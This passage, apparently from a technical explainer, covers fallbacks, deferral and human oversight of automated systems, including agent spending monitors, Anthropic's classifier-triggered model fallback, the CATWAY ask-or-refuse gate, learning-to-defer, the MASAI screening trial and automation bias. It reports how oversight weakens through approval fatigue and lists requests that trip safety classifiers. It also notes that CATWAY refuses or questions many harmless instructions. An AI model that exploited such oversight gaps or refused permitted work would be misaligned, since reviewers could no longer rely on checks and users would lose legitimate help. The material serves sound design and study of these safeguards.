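where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate of braking. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40, or 50 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch when the wall is less than 52 metres away. (If the complex controller might speed up between checks, the margin must be larger.) A monitor that switched at 30 metres would still be acting before the crash, but the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second.

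A wider margin is safer but makes the simple controller take over more often when nothing is wrong. The guarantee also holds only if the monitor's information is correct. If both controllers and the monitor rely on the same distance sensor and it fails, the switch may never happen.

The same reasoning applies to software agents wherever someone can calculate the point of no return. Suppose the shop wants to pay no more than $5,000 in refunds a day without a manager's approval. Ten agents are working at once, and each may have one payment of up to $100 on its way. A monitor that blocks new payments when the completed total reaches $5,000 could let the total reach $6,000. The monitor has to block them at $4,000, or count payments when agents send them instead of when they complete.

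Most agent tasks have no equation, like the one for stopping distance, to calculate the last safe moment to fall back. For example, a shop can't easily tell when a confusing exchange with a customer can no longer be put right. But it can list the actions it can't undo, such as payments and e-mails, and switch to the simpler method just before each one.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safe stop is the last fallback in many systems, and it needs as much design as the others. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 car may rely on a person to take over when alerted, but a car at level 4 or 5 must be able to reach this condition on its own.

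The risk is minimal only compared with the other options at that moment. A car may be able to stop in its lane, pull over to the side, or drive slowly to a safer place. Each option usually leaves the car in a better position than the one before but needs more of its equipment to work. A car that can't steer can only stop where it is, which may be in a fast lane, in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once, as when Waymo's cars stalled in traffic.

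Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in place. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to the company's recall notice, its software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been sensible after a side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

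An agent can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. If it halts after cancelling a customer's order but before refunding her, she has neither the goods nor her money. The designer has to decide how the agent can stop safely at each stage of the task. Before the cancellation, it can leave everything as it is. Afterwards, it might have to restore the order or finish the refund before stopping.

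### Fallbacks that nobody has used

Many engineers distrust fallbacks. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses them in its services. Fallback code runs only in rare emergencies that are hard to recreate in a test, so a mistake can stay hidden for months or years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. Switching methods during a failure can also put a sudden load on another part of the system.

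A fallback can make a failure worse, as it did at Amazon in about 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, and the database that held them couldn't keep up. The team added caches, which kept copies of the data on each web server. If a server's cache failed, that server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, although the original fault affected only the shipping speeds. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped, because they used the same database.

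One server could safely fall back to querying the database, but when a failure made every server do so at once, the database could not handle the load. An AI agent's backup can fail in the same way if a popular model goes down and thousands of businesses send their work to the same substitute within a minute.

AWS also asks why a team wouldn't use the second method all the time if it is reliable enough for an emergency. The database was a poor fallback by this standard, since the team had added the caches because the database couldn't carry the load. Other fallbacks are reliable but give worse results. A fixed refund rule, for example, may be almost always available but make worse decisions than the agent, so it makes sense to use it only when the agent is down.

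Where it can, Amazon removes the need for a fallback by making the main method more reliable or by sending data to servers before they need it. For example, it gives servers new access credentials many hours before the old ones expire, so a short failure in the delivery system does no harm. If a team must keep a second method, Amazon advises running both all the time and sometimes using the second one's answer even when the first has worked. Amazon doesn't call this a fallback, because the second method is part of normal service.

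A cheaper way to test an AI agent's backup is to send it a small share of ordinary cases. Suppose the shop has 10,000 requests a month and sends 1% of them to a backup model that is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. Those 100 cases produce about ten extra errors, which cost $800 at $80 each. If a hidden fault affects one in twenty of the backup's cases, the sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), though someone still has to notice it.

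Sending one query in a hundred by the direct route to the database would not have prevented Amazon's outage. It would have shown that the route worked, but not whether the database could take all the traffic at once. Ordinary cases can reveal mistakes in the backup's logic, but the shop also has to test or reserve enough capacity for the backup to handle everything. Something that happens only in an emergency, such as a shared network failure, may also affect both methods.

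AWS's guidance for agents is more favorable to fallbacks than Amazon's article. This seems reasonable, because Amazon can improve its own database, but a business that rents a model from another company can't repair the model. The guidance still treats untested recovery as a serious mistake and warns that recovery methods that work separately can fail in combination.

### Losing quality without noticing

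A fallback that works too smoothly can hide the original failure. In the same example, suppose the main model is down for one day in a 30-day month and the backup handles every request. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% that day, but the monthly average falls only to 89.7%. The shop makes about 33 extra wrong decisions, which cost it nearly $2,700, and no error message appears because every request gets an answer.

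AWS advises designers to tell users when a fallback has reduced quality. The shop needs to record which method decided each case and report each method's accuracy separately. It should also trigger an alert when the backup's share of cases rises, because a backup that is cheap and draws no attention can become the normal method without anyone choosing it.

### Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback"

A fallback's name can leave out what triggers it. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed a setting of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback". The fallback begins when an automated safety check, called a classifier, blocks a request, though a reader might assume that another model steps in if Opus 5.5 breaks down.

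The replacement is a less capable model, and for these requests that is the purpose, because a weaker model is less useful to someone planning harm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the triggers:

| Request that the classifier flags | What happens with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Riskier offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or penetration testing | Opus 4.8 may answer |
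| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses, such as some virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
| A few tasks in the development of advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The system blocks the request |

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this more narrowly, saying that users can still use Opus 5.5 to write secure code and scan source code for weaknesses.

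The classifiers read files, search results and the model's memory as well as the user's message, so text that the user didn't write can cause a switch. Anthropic's apps show a notice when the model switches and a label for which model answered. The weaker model then answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

Developers who build on Opus 5.5 have to turn on the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that only a block by a classifier triggers it. If Opus 5.5 is overloaded or has a server error, the developer's program receives the error, so a shop could not rely on the fallback to keep its refund desk open during an outage. If the second model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted substitutes for Opus 5.5, so the fallback cannot switch to another company's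 model.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes mistakes developers can make with the same mechanism on a related Anthropic model. Each request must include the fallback setting, but a "try again" button or a helper agent often builds its own requests and may leave it out. Resending the refused conversation to the same model doesn't help, because the text that caused the refusal is still in it. Usage statistics will also be wrong if the developer records the model requested instead of the one that answered. This is easy to miss on later turns, which can go directly to the fallback model without a marker in the answer showing the switch.

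A model's benchmark score can also include answers from its fallback. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, about 8% of the tasks in its main index went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figure for ordinary use was under 5% of sessions, but the two are hard to compare because a session may contain many requests and the switches in the index came mostly from scientific questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and the fallback handled 9% of the tasks, so Opus 4.8 could have earned up to 9 of those 53 points.

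Turning the fallback off doesn't give a clean measure of the first model either. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to this feature in its evaluation software, notes that a refused task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. The software records which model produced each answer, and researchers can set it to report a refusal as an error instead of a wrong answer.

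## When to leave the decision open or pass it on

A system retries or falls back to settle a case now. Deferring takes time, whether the system waits, asks or passes the case on, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the decision enough to justify the delay.

### Waiting for information

Waiting makes sense when new information is likely to arrive, is likely to change the decision, and its benefit outweighs the harm of the delay. Suppose a customer says she posted a faulty kettle back yesterday, and the warehouse scans returned parcels every evening. If the refund agent waits until tonight, the evening scan may confirm that she sent it. Waiting until tonight doesn't help if the parcel can't arrive before next week, or if the shop refunds faulty kettles whether or not they come back.

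The agent also needs a deadline for a reply and a default decision to make if none comes. Otherwise the customer goes without her money, just as she would if the agent had refused.

In breast cancer screening, waiting can be harmful. Suppose a radiologist sees a doubtful shadow on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and considers waiting to compare it with the woman's next one. That image will probably arrive and may well settle the question, but most women in the Swedish programme go one and a half to two years between screenings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues). The paper cites studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the previous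 mammogram. The woman would have had the same delay whether a radiologist missed the signs or chose to wait. Swedish radiologists who are unsure can instead take the case to a meeting where two of them decide together whether to call the woman back for more tests.

### When a question is worth asking

Let C₀ be the expected cost of the best decision the agent can make now. If it asks a question, it gets answer a with probability P(a) and can then make the best decision for that answer, at an expected cost of C_a. The expected fall in decision cost is

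V = C₀ − Σ P(a) × C_a,

where the sum covers every possible answer, including none. The agent should ask only if V, the value of information, is greater than the cost of the question. V can't be negative, because the agent is free to ignore the answer. It is zero if every answer would lead to the same decision. For example, asking whether a customer paid by Visa or Mastercard would reduce the agent's uncertainty, but the answer has no value if the refund is the same either way.

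In the refund example, the cheapest option without a question was store credit, at $4.50. Asking for a receipt cost $1 and reduced the expected loss from errors to $1.60, for a total of $2.60. That assumed every customer replies. Suppose 30% never do, and the agent gives them store credit after a week. Then

V = 4.50 − (0.7 × 1.60 + 0.3 × 4.50) = $2.03.

This is still more than the question's $1 cost, so the agent should ask. The total rises to $3.47 per case. Asking would stop being worthwhile if more than about 66% of customers didn't reply.

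The result depends on what the agent does when customers don't answer. If it paid those customers in full, at an expected cost of $8 each, the total would be $4.52. Giving everyone store credit from the start would then be two cents cheaper.

Silence can also be evidence that a claim is bad. Suppose 75% of customers with bad claims never reply, compared with 25% of the others. The overall share of customers who never reply is still 30%, but a refund to a silent customer is now only 75% likely to be right, so paying her has an expected cost of $20. Asking everyone for a receipt and then paying the silent customers anyway would cost the shop $8.12 per case, compared with $8.00 for paying everyone without asking.

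### CATWAY: execute, ask or refuse

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applied this kind of reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. CATWAY is a gate, a program that decides before the robot acts whether it should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot has three kinds of bolt. Derner gave each combination of action and condition a cost:

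| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.5 for executing it and 0.9 for asking, so the robot should execute it. If the instruction is instead 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 2.0 for executing it and 1.1 for asking, so the robot should ask. A single threshold on the probability that the instruction is clear would lead to the same action in both cases.

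To estimate the probabilities, the language model classifies the instruction ten times and also scores how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it seems. A statistical formula combines the ten votes with the three scores. Derner fitted the formula on 432 household instructions and then left it unchanged for tests on other household instructions, on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and on TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a reasoning step. These are the average costs per instruction:

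| Method | Model answers needed | Household | Factory arm and delivery robot | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Threshold on the ten votes | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that does not | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Derner compared CATWAY with both prompts and with an agent that just writes the robot's plan. CATWAY had significantly lower costs in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 for the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Outside the household set, a threshold on the votes did about as well as CATWAY, so the benefit of CATWAY's more elaborate gate is clearest on the kind of instruction used to fit it.

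CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model settings. However, the plain prompt executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 attempts, so the test can't establish that CATWAY is safer. CATWAY was more cautious with harmless instructions, executing 72% of the clear household ones, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

The experiment also revealed a problem with relying on repeated votes. All ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model setting. The gate then has to decide how much doubt to keep after ten identical votes. Derner's formula for votes alone adds a small number ν of imaginary votes to each condition, so after ten votes for "clear" the probability that the instruction is clear is

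(10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν).

With the costs above, the gate executes the instruction only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. For two of the six settings, the household data gave ν values of 0.447 and 0.562, so a gate that used only the votes asked about every instruction unanimously voted clear in those settings. On TRUST-NAV, its cost per instruction was 0.490 in both settings, compared with about 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY. Derner suggests checking for this fault by counting how often people answer a question by confirming the original instruction, but hasn't tested this check.

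CATWAY applies a fixed penalty to each question and doesn't look ahead to the decision after the reply. Derner also tried a version that did look ahead, as the value-of-information rule requires. When the penalties for the question and the second decision were both counted, that version did slightly worse than CATWAY on household instructions (0.637 against 0.615) and about the same for the new robots.

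No robot moved in these tests, and the replies came from a script that resolved every ambiguity. Real people may give a partial answer or none. Derner also saw test results before defining the 120 candidate designs and the rule for choosing among them, although the choice itself used only the calibration data.

### Coding agents that ask or assume

When a coding agent guesses wrong about what the user meant, its program will often still run without an error message. For example, *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, includes a task that changes "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" to "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'." The new wording could mean sorting the items or grouping them.

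*CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. Its method first looks broadly for possible questions, then tries to keep those whose answers would change what the program does. This filter resembles the value-of-information rule. For all four agents tested, including those built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones, with at most five questions per task.

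In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) found that their system of cooperating agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. That pattern is sensible, but an agent can ask a reasonable number of questions and still leave out the one that matters, so it also has to identify what it is unsure about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports better results from separating confidence in an action from uncertainty about the request. For instance, an agent may be confident that it can sort a list but unsure whether the user wants it sorted.

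The value of an answer also falls as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary fact from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a chosen point in the run, whether or not the agent would have asked. On short tasks with outside tools, they measured how often at least one of three runs succeeded:

| When the agent received the fact | Missing goal | Missing input |
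|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Agents had to learn a missing goal, such as which kind of report the user wants, almost at once, because nearly everything they did depended on it. They could still make some use of a missing input, such as which data to use, if they got it later, perhaps because they had found part of it themselves. The figures are rough, since each column is based on at most 28 combinations of model and task.

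In the paper's tests on software repairs, agents missing a rule that the repair had to follow succeeded 68% of the time if they learned it 90% of the way through and 56% if they never did. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification of any type after the midpoint is worse than none.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late if the agent has misunderstood the goal. Newer models may do better, but a business can avoid the problem by having its agent confirm the goal before it starts work.

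### The trade-off between coverage and error

If neither waiting nor asking the customer would provide the missing information, the system can pass the case on. In selective prediction, it decides the cases it is most confident about and declines the rest, without considering who will receive them. Declining more cases reduces coverage but usually lowers the error rate among the cases it decides.

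Suppose the shop sorts 1,000 refund requests by the agent's confidence. The agent is right on 98% of the top 500, 90% of the next 300 and 70% of the last 200. The clerk is right on 98% of every group, and each of her reviews costs $4.

| Coverage | Error rate on the agent's cases | Errors by agent and clerk together | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100 | $8,000 |
| 80% | 5% | 44 | $4,320 |
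| 50% | 2% | 20 | $3,600 |
| 0% | No cases | 20 | $5,600 |

Cutting the agent's coverage from 100% to 80% halves its error rate, because the 200 requests it gives up contain 60 of its 100 errors. Cutting coverage from 50% to zero costs the shop $2,000 in reviews and prevents no errors, because the clerk is no more accurate than the agent on those requests.

The trade-off exists only if the agent's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Otherwise, the error rate on the cases it keeps would stay at about 10%, however many it keeps.

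### Learning which cases to pass on

As with the camera and the ring, the choice depends on the clerk's accuracy as well as the agent's. Two more requests show that the most doubtful case isn't always the one to pass on:

- A customer paid cash and has no receipt. The agent is only 55% likely to be right, but the clerk has nothing more to go on and is right about half the time. Paying at once has an expected cost of $36, and a review would raise it to $44.
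- A customer returns an expensive phone, and the agent is 94% likely to be right. The clerk can check a fraud register that the agent may not see for privacy reasons, which makes her 99.5% likely to be right. Paying at once has an expected cost of $4.80, and a review would lower it to $4.40.

Of these two requests, the shop should pass the clerk the one the agent is more confident about. The agent can't see the register, but it can learn from past cases that the clerk does especially well on expensive phones. For the cash purchase, capped store credit may be better than either choice.

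Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together for this purpose. A classifier h gives an answer, and a rejector r decides whether to use it (r = 0) or pass the case to an expert (r = 1). Training aims to minimise

L(h, r) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) × 1{r(x) = 1}].

Here x is what the model knows about the case, y is the right answer and m is the expert's answer. E means the average over cases, ℓ is the loss from the classifier's answer, and ℓ_exp is the loss from using the expert, which can include her time as well as her mistakes. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the loss from whoever decided it. If the loss from using the expert is the same on every case, the problem becomes the older one of rejecting cases at a fixed penalty.

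When only mistakes count, the best rule is to pass a case on if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. But L is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to the model usually changes no decisions and so gives no hint of which way to improve. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "pass on" as one more possible answer. The model gives each answer a score, the scores add up to 1, and the training loss for one case is

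−log(score of the right answer) − 1{m = y} × log(score of "pass on").

The second term counts only when the expert was right, so the model learns to favour passing her the kinds of case she usually gets right. Minimising this loss provably leads to the best rule, provided the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

If e is the expert's chance of being right, the score for "pass on" approaches e/(1 + e), and each answer's score approaches its probability divided by 1 + e. For the cash purchase, the agent's best answer scores 0.55/1.5, or 37%, and "pass on" scores 0.5/1.5, or 33%, so the agent decides. For the phone, the scores are 47% and 50%, so the case goes to the clerk.

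Training the two functions together helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests concern electronics, which the clerk always gets right, and 400 concern clothing. A small model can learn either a general rule that is right 75% of the time on both, or a clothing rule that is right on 95% of clothing and 50% of electronics. Trained without the clerk, it would learn the general rule, which gets 750 requests right instead of 680. But if the clerk handles electronics, the clothing rule is better, because it brings the total to 980 right decisions instead of 900.

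A learned rejector can still pass on more cases than necessary. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays, their method passed on 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the estimate, and scored equally well on a standard measure of accuracy.

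### Several experts, limited time and changing cases

When several experts are available, the system can estimate the expected cost of using each one and choose the lowest. It would then send cameras to the clerk who knows cameras and rings to a colleague who knows jewellery. These estimates require past decisions by each clerk on each kind of case, so they will be uncertain for a new clerk or a rare kind of case.

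If the clerks don't have time for every review the agent would request, they should do the ones that save the most money. In the coverage example, a review saves $18.40 on average for the 200 least certain requests and $2.40 for the next 300. A clerk with time for 200 reviews should normally take the 200 least certain requests. But if 50 of those are cash purchases, on which she does no better than the agent, she should review 50 requests from the next group instead. The shop can apply this rule by adding an imaginary fee to every review and raising it until the clerks have time for all the reviews still worth doing.

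A rejector can also go out of date without any change to the model. If the clerk who knew phones leaves, the agent will keep sending phones to someone who may not know them. New kinds of request can also make a rejector out of date. In Derner's tests, one gate used a threshold for doubt that suited household instructions. With the new robots' instructions, it asked a needless question about all 42 that its model had unanimously and correctly called clear. The shop should recheck the accuracy of both the agent and the clerks when the staff or the requests change.

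### Evidence from medicine

Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, which learns when to rely on a medical AI's reading of an image and when to defer to a clinician. It leaves the medical AI unchanged and learns from that system's confidence scores, clinicians' opinions and confirmed diagnoses. On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by an estimated 66%. But the test used past cases, so no clinician had to act on a case that CoDoC had passed to them.

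Research on liver scans gives some evidence that people and models are good at different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (severe scarring), and the model was better at diagnosing the early stages of scarring. Combining the model with radiologists reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

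The strongest evidence from actual care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after follow-up.

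| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the breast screening trial, radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers. The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its limit but did not establish a reduction. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial's three main analyses did not measure overdiagnosis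 (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI's triage resembles deferral in that a model's score directs human effort to selected cases. But the AI never decided a case alone, so its coverage was zero. The score determined only whether a second radiologist would read the examination. It also measured the risk of cancer, not the model's uncertainty. A score of 10 may have low uncertainty and still justify a second reading, because a missed cancer does so much harm.

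The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the other help radiologists received. They saw the risk score for every examination, and the software marked suspicious areas on images from examinations that scored 8 to 10. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists were also told to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Some of the extra cancers may have come from these aids rather than from the choice of who got a second reading.

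Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a design closer to deferral, called "decision referral", in which the software itself writes the report when an examination is very likely to be normal. Researchers tested this design on nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites, but only on past images. The MASAI trial supports using AI to decide which women need a second reader, but it did not test whether AI could safely clear women whose mammograms no radiologist had checked.

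## When to bring in a person

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person can do something useful with it. The refund clerk is an easy example because she has the file in front of her and the money stays in the shop until she decides. A driver who looks up from a film to take over a car at 100 km/h has to work out what is happening while the car keeps moving.

People intervene in four main ways, which differ in what happens before the person responds:

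| Form | What the person does | What the system does until then | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Allows or refuses an action before it happens | Holds the action | The clerk confirms the $80 payment |
| Advice | Answers a question while the system stays in charge | Waits, or works on something else | The clerk tells the agent that a receipt is genuine |
| Takeover | Does the work herself | Carries on or slows down | The clerk writes to the customer and settles the case |
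| Shutdown | Stops the system | Carries on | The manager cuts off the agent's access to payments |

However a person is brought in, they need enough time to act, the information the case requires, better judgement than the system on this case, and the power to change the outcome. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. For example, a clerk with excellent judgement can't help if the agent has already sent the money.

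### Time to act

The best evidence on how long a person needs to take over comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle and then ask the driver to take control. Takeover time usually means the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found no figure that suits every situation. In one set of 520 results they cite, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

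An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 714 metres in 25.7 seconds. A single experiment can also understate how much drivers vary. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a mean of 3.12 seconds for 30 people in a simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. A designer who relied on that result alone would expect almost everyone to respond within five seconds.

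Some of the variation in how quickly drivers take over has known causes. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover. Drivers who were holding a device or looking at something else took longer. Age had no consistent effect.

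Some cars give far too little warning. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars prompted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. A driver with an average takeover time would have responded some two seconds after that. Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more time than they need improves outcomes, but that too much extra time makes them worse, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and adding a margin.

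A designer should allow time for a person's actions to take effect after they take over from a system. Wang and Zhou studied drivers on real roads who were supervising systems that steer and control speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The drivers mostly chose when to take over, and the gap was already shrinking, so these figures don't show that the system would have done better.

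A software agent can often wait longer for a person than a self-driving car can. If the agent holds a payment for review, a clerk can take an hour over it, provided the customer can wait, but she needs to act much sooner if a faulty agent is sending a payment every minute.

### Information and the out-of-the-loop problem

A person who has left the work to a machine may not know enough to resume it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People who had left the decisions entirely to the computer understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. The problem was smaller when people had kept part of the decision.

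Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hard parts and fewer chances to practice. If the refund agent handles every ordinary request for two years, the clerk will see only unusual ones, and a new clerk will never learn what an ordinary request looks like.

A person can give the wrong answer even when the system asks a clear question at the right time. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

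Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The car had been doing the right thing until a human assistant intervened. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't give a cause. The assistant may have had a poor picture or misread a good one.

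*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility of a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence. More broadly, it criticises Waymo for using assistants abroad, who make up half of its remote workforce and need only a local licence. The use of assistants abroad can't explain this mistake, because the assistant involved was in Michigan.

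A request to approve a refund can fail because it gives too little information. If a clerk sees only "Pay $80 to this customer?", she has nothing to check. She needs the customer's messages, the order record and the agent's reason for asking. The agent's summary is quicker to read, but if the agent opened the wrong order, the summary will describe that order convincingly.

### Better judgement, and automation bias

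Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those whose aid failed to mention the events responded correctly to 59%, even though their instruments showed what was happening. Students also often followed the aid's wrong recommendations.

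Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast images after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
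| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The danger may be smaller in ordinary practice, since radiologists who work with a system for months can learn where it fails.

This means that if the clerk sees the agent's answer first, the shop shouldn't base its calculation on how accurate she is on her own. The earlier calculation assumed that she decides 2% of cases wrongly. Suppose instead that she approves every right refund but catches only half of the wrong ones. The agent is wrong on 10% of these requests, so 5% still go wrong. The expected cost is $4 for her time plus $4 for errors (5% of $80), or $8 in total. Paying at once without her also costs $8. If she catches fewer than half of the errors, the shop loses money by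 asking her.

One remedy is for the clerk to record her own decision before she sees the agent's. This takes longer, but it prevents her from simply copying the agent's answer. It makes most sense for the few cases where an error would be serious.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents may ask for permission many times a day, and Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 93% of requests. The company attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because almost all are harmless.

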